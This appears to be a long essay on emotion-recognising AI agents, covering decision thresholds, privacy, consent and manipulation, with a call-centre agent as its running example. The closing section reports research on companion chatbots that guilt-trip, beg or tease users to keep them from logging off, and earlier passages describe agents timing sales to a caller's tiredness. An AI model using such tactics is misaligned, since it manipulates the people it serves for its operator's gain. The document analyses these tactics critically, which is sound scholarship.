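The agent should slow its speech without asking, because a question would bother the caller more than the slower speech would. Before doing anything drastic, it should ask if that is little trouble to the caller, even when p is well above the 80% threshold for acting. At p = 90%, for example, marking the record straight away is worth 5, while asking first is worth 8.

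A person's answer can be unhelpful or misleading. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) allows for both possibilities in a similar choice, where a robot that has failed at a task can either try the repair it thinks is right or question a person first. In the worked example, asking has a cost of 3. A robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time has an expected cost of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy the expected costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The threshold for acting is 59% accuracy. It rises to 82% if the cost of asking is 1, and if that cost is 10, the robot should never ask.

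People have reasons to answer "Are you upset?" inaccurately. Suppose 30% of distressed callers say they're fine, and 5% of the others say yes in the hope of better treatment. A flagged caller who says yes is then 78% likely to be distressed, still just short of the threshold for marking his record. The agent would do better to ask about the action: "Would you like a note on your account so that you get more time to pay?" He can answer that without examining his feelings, and a yes makes the note much less harmful if the software was wrong about him.

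*Speejis* (2025) describes software that adds emojis to voice messages according to the emotion in the speaker's voice. Its developers interviewed people who tried it, and the paper suggests that letting users define what they intend may sometimes be better than using what the AI has correctly recognised.

An agent should also first look for evidence it can get without bothering anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can keep searching for missing information or ask a busy human. The best policy is to ask at once when a question places little burden on the person. As that burden grows, the agent should allow one, three or even six failed searches before asking. The phone company's agent could start by checking the caller's account.

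### Agents that check their reading

Telephone systems have long confirmed spoken input before acting on it. *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model* (2025) describes one that asked the user to confirm commands such as "Call X" before dialling. Few systems ask the user to confirm an inferred emotion before acting on it.

In *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a companion agent of the same name that people tell about events in their day. Nineteen adults used it for 14 days and completed 1,093 sessions. PAIR inferred their emotions from text alone, including transcripts of anything they said aloud. After each conversation, they rated how well it had understood them and were asked to correct it if the rating was 4 or lower out of 7. Fourteen of the 19 said they valued its clarifying and follow-up questions. One felt it had a good grasp of her situation after "going back and forth three,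 four times".

The checks had limits. How well people felt understood had little to do with how closely PAIR's estimates matched their own ratings, which they gave without seeing the estimates. A caller's agreement that the agent has understood him is therefore weak evidence that its emotion score was accurate. People felt 0.27 points less pleasant on a nine-point scale after sessions that needed a correction, and 0.56 points more pleasant after the others, though the misunderstanding rather than the correction may have caused the drop. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a longer account of the trial by Quan, Ding and colleagues, adds that PAIR sometimes failed to retain corrections people had already made.

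Asking can also make people less careful. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an experiment in which users were least likely to report errors in the parts of an answer that the assistant had already asked them about. A caller who has just confirmed that he is worried about money may assume that the payment plan he then hears takes this into account. The paper recommends that the system itself more thoroughly check the parts of its answer that it has asked about.

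Some developers instead train agents to treat the user's feeling as a fact. Sympatheia is a voice assistant that adapts to emotion. To create its training replies, its developers told a language model what the user was feeling and instructed it to address the feeling explicitly. *Sympatheia* (2026) reproduces the instructions. An agent trained this way and then connected to the phone company's software would console 285 people who aren't distressed for every 70 who are.

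### What breaks the calculation

The threshold works only if p is a true frequency, and earlier results on calibration give little reason to assume that it is. Even a calibrated score can become miscalibrated when the callers change. Suppose the company calibrates its software on the line for overdue accounts, where a flag is right 54% of the time. On the general line the same flag is right only 20% of the time, but the software will still report 54%. For any action where b and h are equal, the agent will then act when it shouldn't.

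Repeated flags in one call are not independent evidence of distress, because they come from the same voice, phone line and software. The software flags distressed callers 4.7 times as often as others (0.70 / 0.15), so each independent flag would multiply the odds of distress by 4.7. From starting odds of 1 to 19, one flag raises the probability to 20%. Two independent flags would raise it to 53% and three to 84%, which is enough to mark the record. But if the software flagged a man because his voice is naturally shrill, it will probably flag him again a minute later, and the second and third flags add almost no evidence about whether he is distressed.

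Averaging scores has the same weakness. If each reading has an error variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of the average of n readings is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

Taking more readings shrinks only the second term. If the correlation between readings is 0.5, the average of a hundred readings still has just over half the variance of a single reading. More readings don't reduce an error that is always in the same direction. PAIR's estimates of arousal after its conversations were about 1.1 points too low on average, and more sessions wouldn't have corrected that.

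The hit and false-alarm rates also change once people know that the system is listening. One of PAIR's users softened her wording because the agent took her emotions to be "way too extreme", and another learned to state his feelings outright. Callers to a billing line have stronger incentives to change how they speak. If they hear that a shaky voice gets them more time to pay, some will fake one. If that doubled the false-alarm rate to 30%, only 11% of flagged callers would be distressed, which would barely justify speaking slowly. Others will hide their distress if they expect a mark on their record, which lowers the hit rate.

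The agent's response can change the emotion it measures next. Suppose it wrongly tells a calm man that it can hear how upset he is. He replies sharply out of irritation, the score rises, and the agent takes the rise as confirmation. The agent can also err in the other direction. PAIR made its second estimate from a transcript that included its own guidance, and its arousal estimates were on average 0.1 points too low before the conversation and 1.1 points too low after it. Perhaps the soothing language in the transcript lowered the second estimate, although people reported feeling slightly more activated on average.

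Such loops also make the company's records hard to interpret. If flagged callers usually sound calmer by the end of the call, the agent's slower speech may have helped, they may have calmed down anyway, or they may never have been distressed. To find out, the company would have to leave the agent's manner unchanged for a random share of flagged callers and ask both groups how they felt. It could safely withhold slower speech this way, but not a response that someone in danger might need.

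### Melissa Lucio

The case of Melissa Lucio, the Texas mother whose death sentence came up earlier, shows how much harm a misreading can do, although it involved no software. Her two-year-old daughter Mariah died in February 2007, and police questioned Lucio that night for about five hours. The 138th Judicial District Court of Cameron County's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, her trial judge's 2024 review of the case, quotes Texas Ranger Victor Escalon's testimony to the jury about her lowered head and averted eyes: "right there and then, I knew she did something." He called the difference between guilty and innocent people "black and white" and said that an honest suspect gets upset and asks for a lawyer.

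Escalon's hit rate and false-alarm rate were unknown. The psychologist Saul Kassin writes in *False confessions a current matter of life and death* that research has consistently found such cues useless for telling truth from deception. If innocent people slump as often as guilty ones, the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, and by Bayes' rule her posture does not change the probability of guilt.

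Paramedics and detectives also thought that Lucio showed too little emotion for a grieving mother. They could all have been relying on the same idea of how mothers grieve, so their agreement may not have been real corroboration. The Innocence Project, which helps represent Lucio, cites a trauma expert who concluded that she had survived years of abuse by suppressing strong emotion (*Trial Judge Recognizes Melissa Lucio's Innocence*, 2025). The questioning may also have affected her manner. According to Kassin, officers yelled at her and made her look at photographs of her dead child. The trial court excluded all the expert evidence that the defence offered to explain her demeanour, so the jury never heard it.

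Prosecutors used Escalon's testimony but relied mainly on what Lucio said under questioning, including that she was responsible for what had happened, and on a medical examiner who said that only abuse could explain the injuries. In 2024 the trial judge, Arturo Nelson, concluded that Lucio was innocent and that Mariah had died after an accidental fall. He also found, based on a sworn statement by Lisa Feldman Barrett, that Escalon's testimony was false and had probably influenced the jury.

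On 24 September 2026 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals rejected Nelson's conclusions by five votes to four (ABC News, *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row*, 2026). The majority explained that the findings "exclusively reflect Applicant's interpretation of the evidence and are often unsupported" (Runnels, *Lower court's findings on Melissa Lucio's innocence struck down*, 2026). The court did not adopt any of them, including those about Lucio's demeanour. Prosecutors had conceded that the state withheld important evidence at her trial.

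Lucio is still on death row. On 7 December the district attorney, Luis Saenz, who had earlier agreed that her conviction should not stand, asked for her to be executed on 8 April 2027 (Runnels, 2026, *Melissa Lucio's execution requested for April 8*). Her lawyers are contesting the date and preparing to go to the US Supreme Court (Davies, 2026, *New execution date sought for Melissa Lucio*).

### People guess too

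People act on guesses about what others feel. A shop assistant who sees a customer frown offers help, and nobody checks how often she is wrong. If a phone company's software infers customers' feelings as accurately as its staff do, holding it to a stricter standard may seem unfair.

The objection is right for small adjustments. The threshold for speaking slowly is 10% whoever is listening, and many human guesses would pass it. People are also fairly good at knowing when to check. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) found that whether people asked a question or went ahead depended on how unsure they were combined with how bad a mistake would be, roughly in line with the calculation.

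A guess made in conversation is also easy to correct. The frowning customer says she has forgotten her glasses, and the assistant drops the idea that she is annoyed. Lucio's case shows that this works only if the listener is willing to change his mind. By the Innocence Project's count, Lucio asserted her innocence 86 times aloud and 35 times by shaking her head, and the officers kept questioning her. An agent that asks the caller and remembers the answer could do better than the officers. But a caller can't correct a score he doesn't know about, and many products act on such scores without telling him.

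Software also makes far more mistakes than any one employee would. If the phone company takes two million calls a year at the rates above, its software will wrongly flag 285,000 of them. A large staff might make as many mistakes, but they would be unlikely to keep misreading the same caller. If each employee independently has a 15% chance of misreading a calm man, the chance that five in a row misread him is about 1 in 13,000. But if the software flags him because of the way he always talks, it may misread him on every call. His bank's software may do the same if it comes from the same supplier.

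## Whether people may object to being read correctly

A caller might not want the phone company's agent to detect whether he is angry, frightened or bored, even if it were always right. Alexandra Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy at Leiden University, argues that he would have good reason to object. She imagines a system that is perfectly accurate for everyone in every culture, so her argument doesn't depend on errors.

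### The surgeon

Prégent's main example is a surgeon. In the version in Universiteit Leiden's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026), she arrives at a hospital to operate, and a system flags her as emotionally unstable. Her employer takes her aside and stops her from operating. The system has detected real distress, caused by a painful divorce and concern for one of her children. She had deliberately left those worries at home and now has to explain them to her employer.

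The thesis calls her Marie. Her colleagues know her for her composure, and after a bad morning in a custody dispute she is looking forward to clearing her head at work. A screen linked to the hospital's monitors reads "Not emotionally ready to proceed" and temporarily blocks her from signing orders before surgery. The nurses and doctors around her look up in surprise.

The hospital has judged both how Marie feels and whether she can operate safely. It is right that she is distressed, but her safety depends on how well surgeons perform when distressed, and on how well she does in particular, so even a system that read emotions perfectly could get that wrong. To isolate the privacy complaint, suppose the screen showed only "distressed" and the hospital let her operate. She would still have to tell her colleagues about the divorce or leave them to guess.

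Something similar seems to have happened to a real worker. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) includes a healthcare aide's account of a pregnant colleague whose emotions were monitored by their employer's software. The employer spoke to the colleague about her negative emotions and lack of warmth towards patients. She had not told the employer she was pregnant, but felt forced to reveal it to explain the readings. The employer eventually told her to improve or quit, and she left. The account is second-hand, but it shows how a correct reading can force someone to disclose much more than the emotion.

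### The argument for emotional privacy

Prégent's argument can be put in four steps:

1. People ordinarily control much of what others learn about their feelings.
2. A system that reads feelings reliably takes that control away.
3. Losing that control matters even if no further harm follows.
4. So people have a reason to object to being read, even correctly.

An obvious objection to the first step is that people blush, sigh and snap at one another without meaning to. Prégent agrees, and thinks social life depends on it, so she distinguishes two kinds of emotional privacy. People lose *actual* emotional privacy whenever someone else picks up a feeling they wanted to hide. They keep *standing* emotional privacy as long as they can still influence what others make of them, for example by smiling through their irritation or confiding in one friend and not another. In her view, only the loss of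 standing emotional privacy violates a right. If a nurse notices that Marie is tense, Marie loses only actual emotional privacy. With the monitor, she also loses standing emotional privacy, because her efforts to appear composed become useless.

People outside the modern West also seem to want this control. Prégent cites Irwin Altman's 1975 work on societies with very different ideas of physical privacy, including the Javanese and the Ngadju Dayak of Borneo. People in these societies still carefully concealed at least part of their emotional lives.

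The second step depends on whether the system reads perceived or felt emotion. A system that estimates perceived emotion can correctly report that a furious man sounds calm without taking away any of his control. Only accurate readings of what he feels would do that, and systems have so far done badly when tested against people's own reports of their feelings. Prégent admits that the technology she imagines may never arrive, but replies that the same concern applies, to a lesser degree, to any system that makes feelings easier to read. Even software that is often wrong could do this if it picked up a slight tremor that most listeners would miss or politely ignore.

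### What the shop assistant does

Another objection to the second step is that faces and voices are public, and shop assistants read them all day. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has made a similar point about security cameras, arguing that if a person may watch the street from her window, privacy theorists need to explain why filming it is wrong. Annabelle Lever replied that the state has coercive power over the people it films, and Benjamin Goold replied that institutions can monitor people and keep the data. Ryberg answered that neither reply shows a violation of *privacy*.

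Prégent argues that human and machine reading differ in kind. People interpret one another as part of a conversation, using what they know of the situation, and can change their minds, whereas a system classifies people from outside the conversation. She compares this to the change from mobile phones to smartphones, in which small improvements eventually produced a different kind of device. But she assumes by definition that a fully working system differs in kind from a human reader, so Ryberg could reject the definition.

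A simpler reply is that people may object to what is done with a correct reading. The shop assistant notices that a customer is close to tears, perhaps pretends she hasn't, and forgets about it by the evening. If she wrote down each customer's name and mood in a notebook, customers would object, even though she had noticed nothing more about them.

She also sees each customer only now and then. A phone company's software could score every call a man makes for years, and a supplier that also served his bank could combine the two records. Anyone who talks to him may notice that he is low that day, but only the combined record would show that he has been low since March.

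The customer can also see the assistant. If she frowns at his tone, he learns something about her and can explain himself. The caller may not know that the agent is scoring him, and he can't tell the score from its friendly voice.

People can do all of these things too. A supervisor who silently listens to calls and keeps notes on customers' tempers is open to the same complaints. The reply is therefore more useful than one based on a difference in kind between people and software, because it explains why some human observation is objectionable and applies to the imperfect software that companies can buy today.

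### Whether the loss matters by itself

The third step is the hardest to defend. A critic might say that a correct reading harms only people who are deceiving others, and that everyone else would gain from more honesty. Prégent answers that people also conceal their feelings for good reasons. She imagines a minister who apologises on television after a teenager dies in a knife attack, while an app on viewers' phones rates her remorse at 10%. Commentators discuss the score instead of what she said. A public apology also acknowledges what happened and says what will be done about it. Doctors and police officers who often deal with traumatic events can't feel each one afresh, but their apologies can still matter to the families.

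The example is persuasive, but the harm it shows, a failed apology, is a result of the loss of control. The third step is that the loss matters even without such a harm. Suppose an agent correctly detects that a caller is sad, does nothing about it and deletes the score, and the caller never finds out. The philosopher Kevin Macnish holds that people lose privacy only when somebody learns something about them. On his view the caller has lost no privacy, just as the owner of a stolen diary has lost none if the thief never reads it.

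Prégent disagrees, arguing that once the monitoring is in place, people can no longer manage how they come across, whether or not anyone looks at the results. Her argument is convincing when people know about the monitoring, because they start to behave differently, but much less so for the sad caller, who behaves as he would have anyway. It is easier to defend a weaker version of the third step, that the loss matters even if nobody misuses the reading. That version is enough for most real cases, since companies rarely pay for readings they don't intend to use.

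Marie might also want the hospital to stop her. In *The right to privacy and the deep self*, Menges (2024) argues that others must not make personal information about us flow unless this expresses our "deep self", roughly our stable and basic desires, and does not conflict with it. A committed surgeon wants her patients to be safe, so the alert might not infringe her right to privacy. Prégent considers this a flaw in Menges's account, but a hospital could reasonably see it as a strength. Prégent does allow that other interests can outweigh emotional privacy, but she would have the hospital replace the public alert about Marie with confidential checks unless it can show that only the alert keeps patients safe.

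### What workers and patients say

Asking people about emotion inference can show whether they recognise the interest that Prégent describes, but not whether reading them correctly wrongs them. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 US workers in 2021. Six knew that their employer used software to infer their emotions. The other nine imagined that the monitoring already in place at their work, such as security cameras, could do so.

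Participants regarded the software as a deep violation of privacy, and some objected to correct readings as well as mistaken ones. One teacher said the software might show that she was really happy in her job, and added, "I don't know that anybody needs to know that either." A social worker was content for her employer to ask how she felt, since she could choose whether to answer, but she objected to software that inferred it from her writing or body. Both women were defending control over what they disclosed, much as Prégent does.

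In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi surveyed a nationally representative sample of 300 US adults, as well as 385 people of colour, people of minority genders and people with mental illness. Participants judged 56 scenarios in which an employer or healthcare provider inferred emotions from images or language, for 14 different purposes. They generally judged the scenarios unfavourably, even though each one assumed that people had consented and that the results would stay confidential.

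Participants' views varied considerably with the purpose. At work, they were more positive about improving safety and supporting the mental health of groups than about medical diagnosis. In healthcare, they judged all but one of the purposes more negatively, even though these fitted the aims of care. The second sample was more worried about privacy than the first, but more positive about uses that could improve support and access to care.

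People's written comments were mixed too. Roemmich, Corvite and colleagues analysed what 395 US adults wrote about using such software in mental healthcare. In Roemmich and Andalibi's summary of the comments from both settings, people saw possible benefits but feared that the technology could worsen the problems it was meant to solve. In an article for the University of Michigan, Andalibi reports that a third of respondents saw no benefit to themselves as employees. The university says her survey of the US public, presented in 2025, also found discomfort with the technology.

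All of these studies come from one research group and cover only the United States. They also can't fully separate dislike of being read from fear of being misread. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, who studied workers' views, argue that some of the harms would remain even if developers fixed inaccuracy and bias.

### Performing for the machine

People who know that a system is reading them can try to regain some control by faking or hiding emotions. In the interviews, a customer service worker said the software prompted her to smile more if it classified her as not "perky enough". A teacher's employer analysed her face and voice during remote lessons. She lowered her tone and controlled her expression so that the software wouldn't reveal that she was stressed or disagreed with an automated lesson plan.

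Sociologists use the term emotional labour for producing or suppressing feelings because a job requires it. Roemmich and colleagues found that workers also do it to keep their real feelings private. This work is tiring. The customer service worker said the monitoring drained her, and a man in a call centre said it used up energy he could have put into his job. Andalibi reports that trying to make the system read them favourably distracts workers and reduces their performance. One participant, who had several health conditions, told her group that knowing about the analysis would itself damage their mental health (University of Michigan).

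Better software, which read felt emotion instead of perceived emotion, would make this problem worse, because looking cheerful would no longer be enough and a worker would have to be cheerful. The teacher's employer was already asking for something like that when it used the software's results to coach her and told her, "That's not how you should be feeling".

### Consent

Consent can answer the argument only if the person knows what he is agreeing to, because otherwise agreeing doesn't give him control over his feelings. Most people don't know that software for inferring emotions exists, according to Georgia Tech (2025), and Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade* warns employees that their boss might not have to tell them about it. A message that the company may record calls for training isn't enough to inform a caller. He would need to know that the agent estimates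 his emotions, what it may do as a result, and who can see the estimate and for how long.

People also have to be able to refuse emotion tracking without being penalised. One call-centre worker told Roemmich and colleagues that his employer had asked staff to sign a document allowing cameras to track their emotions. He said everyone who wanted to keep their job had to sign, and a colleague who refused had to leave. Such unequal power is one of the reasons given in the EU's AI Act for its ban on emotion recognition at work. A phone company's customers are freer to refuse than its staff, but not much freer if refusing means waiting forty minutes for a human. A fair choice would give customers the same wait and the same offers whether or not they agreed.

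Prégent thinks that even free and informed consent has limits. It can cover a short, narrowly defined reading, such as one at an airport checkpoint. But Marie, a surgeon and a mother in a custody dispute, can't agree to be read only as a surgeon, because the system will also pick up her distress as a mother. Prégent also argues that where social life depends on people managing what they show, one person's consent can't justify a change that affects everyone.

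That last claim seems too strong for a single phone call. One caller's consent hardly affects anyone else, and overriding it would reduce his control over his own feelings. The claim becomes more plausible as more people consent. If nearly all calm customers let the agent read them, the company may start to suspect that those who refuse are hostile, and refusing will then reveal something too.

The microphone may also pick up other people. If the caller's wife says something sharp in the background or his child starts crying, software that scores all the sound on the line will score them too. Nobody has asked them, they may not know the agent is listening, and the caller can't consent on his wife's behalf. The company can reduce the problem by isolating the caller's voice and discarding the others before it estimates any emotions.

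A system can also affect bystanders when it reads only the person who chose it. Prégent imagines a man named Alfred who has agreed to let his glasses and watch track his stress. At dinner the devices detect sexual desire when his friend's spouse speaks, and two other guests see "arousal spike (87%)" on his phone. The spouse didn't agree to be part of that result.

### Readings that last

Two versions of the phone company's agent could both correctly notice that a caller is upset and slow down. The first discards its estimate after replying, and the second writes "upset" in his record. The caller has the same experience in both calls, but people he has never spoken to can read the second agent's estimate and use it for purposes that didn't exist when he called.

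Privacy theorists have worried about this since the mid-twentieth century. Prégent describes how the spread of computers and databanks shifted attention from intrusion to the storage and reuse of personal information. Herman Tavani and James Moor asked whether someone who willingly gives information to one party has also allowed that party to sell it. Emotion readings can also come from equipment installed for another purpose. *WELD* (2025) describes a collection of workers' facial expressions recorded over several years through one organisation's existing security infrastructure. A single reading may reveal little, but several years of them could show roughly when an employee's marriage began to fail.

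Forgetting doesn't remove every objection. The first agent still reads the caller, who can't read it in return, and Prégent would say that Marie loses her emotional privacy before anyone opens a stored file. But an agent that forgets can't build up or share a history of the caller's moods, so the loss is much smaller.

The company also has to make sure that the agent's estimate is gone. If it deletes the score but keeps the recording, later software can score the call again, perhaps more accurately. If the agent said "I can hear that this is upsetting", the estimate is still in the transcript. A decision can also outlast the score. A man who accepted a two-year contract while he was upset is still bound by it after the agent no longer has a record of why it made the offer.

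Remembering can also help a caller, for example if he doesn't want to explain on every call that he needs the agent to speak slowly. The agent can store that request without storing any emotion. The caller chose to make the request, knows the company has it, and can ask the company to change it.

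## When responding to an inferred emotion is manipulation

Even a caller who has freely agreed to let the agent estimate his emotions can object to how it uses the estimate. If it detects that he is worn out and picks that moment to push a two-year contract, he may feel that the company has manipulated him. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it. Philosophers agree on many clear cases, such as Iago's treatment of Othello, but disagree about what makes them manipulation. Their answers lead to different verdicts on some things an agent might do.

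### Hidden influence, faulty feelings and indifference

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. It contrasts manipulation with persuasion, which offers people reasons or incentives to weigh, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. People who are persuaded or coerced understand what is happening and make the decision themselves. A manipulator interferes with the decision without their knowledge. If your friends parade martinis in front of you when you are trying not to drink, they tempt you but don't manipulate you. If they secretly arrange for you to see articles about the calories in alcohol, they do manipulate you, even though you agree that you should drink less.

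In Robert Noggle's 1996 account, a manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, a desire for something they have no reason to want, or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) objects that nagging and peer pressure seem manipulative but needn't produce a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle's 2025 account adds that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake.

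The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and choose a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons for it. He first called this carelessness, but later switched to "indifference". He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "careless" wrongly suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan very carefully.

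The accounts disagree most clearly about open guilt trips. In an example from Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip. Because she can see exactly what he is doing, Susser and colleagues deny that he manipulates her. They say he persuaded her with bad reasons if she could have resisted, and coerced her if she couldn't. Klenk thinks the guilt trip is plainly manipulation. He adds that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it. On that view, governments might teach the public to be more alert instead of restraining the companies that do it.

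Klenk's account has the opposite problem, because it covers too much. It counts a parent who tricks a toddler into the bath as a manipulator. Klenk accepts this because he thinks manipulation is often permissible. So on his account, showing that an agent manipulates a caller doesn't show that it wrongs the caller.

### Four responses on the billing line

The table applies the three accounts to things the phone company's agent could do. The calmer tone appears twice because the verdict depends on why the company chose it.

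| Response | Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | Noggle: faulty belief, desire or emotion | Klenk: indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calmer tone, to help the caller follow the explanation | no | no | no |
| Calmer tone, so that he drops the dispute | yes | yes | yes |
| Open offer of a discount, made only to angry callers | no | no | no |
| Retention deal pressed on him because he sounds tired | yes | yes, if it goes against his better judgement | yes |
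| Sad voice to delay his goodbye | no, if he sees what it is for | yes | yes |

A slower, quieter voice can make an explanation easier to follow. But suppose the company adopted it because soothed callers are less likely to insist on a refund, without caring whether it gave them any reason to drop their claims. The caller has been charged twice, so his anger fits the situation, and the agent is talking him out of it. He doesn't notice that the tone is affecting what he asks for. Shlomo Cohen, another philosopher the Stanford encyclopedia discusses, would probably call even the kindly version manipulation. He also thinks manipulation is not typically bad, since people routinely calm one another's insecurities to make conversation easier, so his disagreement with the table is mostly about the word "manipulation".

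A discount gives the angry caller a real reason to stay, and he can weigh ten dollars off without knowing why the agent offered it. Polite callers who never hear of the discount have a complaint about fairness, which a definition of manipulation doesn't cover. The discount could still become manipulative if the agent used it to distract the caller from the forty dollars the company owes him. Noggle counts this as manipulation too, because attention falls short of its ideal when it goes to something less relevant to the choice.

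The retention deal is a clearer case. Suppose it takes five dollars a month off the bill in return for a two-year contract, and the agent repeats the offer each time the caller declines. The caller knows that phone companies want to keep their customers, but he doesn't know that this one timed its offer based on his voice. If he would refuse after a night's sleep and accepts only to get off the phone, he is acting against his own judgement. The philosopher Michael Cholbi has argued that manipulators can wear people down until they form intentions that don't reflect their values. He relied on ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs out with use, but large replication studies have found little support for it. The argument about the phone call doesn't depend on this theory, since someone who badly wants a call to end may agree to whatever ends it. The company could show good faith by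 keeping the offer open until the next day.

The software may also be wrong about the caller. If he isn't tired and turns the deal down, Susser and colleagues would say that the company only attempted to manipulate him. On Klenk's account, the company's action was still manipulative, because manipulation depends on how the company chose its method. This seems the better test, because a company shouldn't be judged less harshly for having inaccurate software.

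In the last case, the caller says goodbye and the agent replies in a small, sad voice, "Oh. You're going already?" He may know that the agent is trying to keep him from leaving. Susser and colleagues could answer that something is still hidden if he doesn't know that the company picked the voice because it keeps people on the line. But if the company announced this on its website and the voice still kept people on the line, their objection would no longer apply, while Klenk's would. If the agent has no feelings to hurt, the caller's guilt is misplaced, and Noggle would object for that reason.

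Klenk's account is the easiest to apply to a company, because the evidence is in the company's design documents, tests and training rewards rather than in callers' minds. The hidden-influence account better explains why the retention deal is hard to resist. The caller could put off the decision if he knew that someone was taking advantage of his tiredness, but he doesn't know.

### Whom the agent works for

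Suppose the caller also has his own shopping agent. One evening he tells it to order a $900 phone, and it detects that he sounds upset. It reminds him that he asked it to hold large purchases until morning when he is upset, and says it will order the phone now if he still wants it. A seller's agent would use much the same signal to press the sale, but this agent uses it to carry out the caller's own plan. He knows the agent is influencing him, hears why, and can overrule the agent.

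If the agent instead pretended that the shop's website was down, it would be manipulating him, even if he was grateful in the morning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who manipulates a friend into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. This may be justified, but an honest way to help her would have been better. A shopping agent can nearly always help honestly, because it can ask the user for instructions in advance and remind him of them.

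The two agents also have different reasons to avoid mistakes, so their thresholds for acting, h / (h + b), differ. Suppose the shopping agent saves an upset user $20 of regret on average, and a needless delay costs him the equivalent of $5. Its threshold is 5 / 25, or 20%. Suppose the phone company earns $30 by pressing the deal on a tired caller, and loses only a dollar's worth of time by pressing it on anyone else. If its agent counts only the company's money, the threshold is 1 / 31, or about 3%. The phone company's agent will therefore act on much weaker evidence, and its threshold will fall further as it gets better at closing the deal.

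A personal agent can serve interests other than its user's if its maker earns money from someone else. This is one reason a Meta patent application attracted attention. The Hacker News (2026) describes the application, which Meta filed in December 2025 and became public on 2 July 2026. Smart glasses, a watch or another device would record the wearer's speech, and a model would estimate emotions from the words and the delivery, including sighs and laughs. The system would link each estimate to the time, the place and the wearer's activity, then summarise the patterns over a day or a month. One sample summary reads, "You sigh most frequently before bed, and you're happiest when with friends." Some versions would also use pupil size, blink rate and the posts the wearer looks at.

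One use presented in the filing is a fitness coach that would ease off if the wearer sounded discouraged and might "admonish" someone who seemed to be slacking. If the wearer chose the exercise goal and the coach openly tells him off, this is closer to the shopping agent than to the retention deal. An advertiser could use the same log to learn that he is most easily persuaded just before bed. eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions* (2026) reports that Josh Golin, who runs the advocacy group Fairplay, told reporters he saw the filing as part of Meta's effort to profit from ads aimed at people's emotional vulnerabilities. The uses reported from the filing concern coaching, so his objection is to Meta's business model.

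No such product exists. The Next Web's *Meta patented an AI system that listens to your voice all day* (2026) reported that Meta had received the patent, but the document published in July is an application. The article also quotes a Meta spokesperson saying that the company often files patents for concepts "that may or may not be implemented".

Golin's worry has a precedent, though it didn't involve voice analysis. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook strategy document. According to the report, the company could tell from posts, pictures and other online activity when teenagers as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", and advertisers could target them at such moments. Facebook called the report misleading and said the analysis was not for targeting ads. Susser and colleagues point out that Facebook didn't deny that its insights *could* be used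 this way.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, a romantic partner or a source of support. Most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they profit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) investigates what happens when users try to leave. It first reports that users said goodbye to the chatbot in between 11.5% and 23.2% of cases across three collections of conversations, and more often in longer conversations.

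The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, the language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four rounds of messages with a companion, and typed a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people classified the companions' replies to the goodbyes. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used what the researchers call emotional manipulation, with the share ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. No replies did on the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation.

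The most common tactic, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, made up 34% of the manipulative replies. Another 21% implied that leaving would hurt the companion, and 13% described the companion holding the user back. The test measured how often the apps do this, but not whether anyone designed them to.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people chat by text for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. When people said goodbye, the companion replied with a message that depended on their randomly assigned group. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

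| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm day (control) | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Begs the user not to leave because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
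| Says it has one more thing to tell them | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the control message did. The statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, not to enjoyment or guilt. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied again, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening.

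The sad voice on the billing line is most like the companion that begs, which kept people talking only about 26 seconds longer than the control. Guilt may have played no part because people had talked to the companion for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find it much harder to leave.

The most effective tactic was also the least resented. Only 4% of people who replied to the promise of one more thing reacted negatively, compared with 21% for begging and 33% for the grabbed arm. This gives some support to Susser and colleagues' concern about influence that people don't recognise. It also means a company can't rely on complaints to find its most effective manipulation. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that these tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and speak badly of it, particularly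 when the companion was needy or coercive. A company that measures only time spent in the app would miss these effects.

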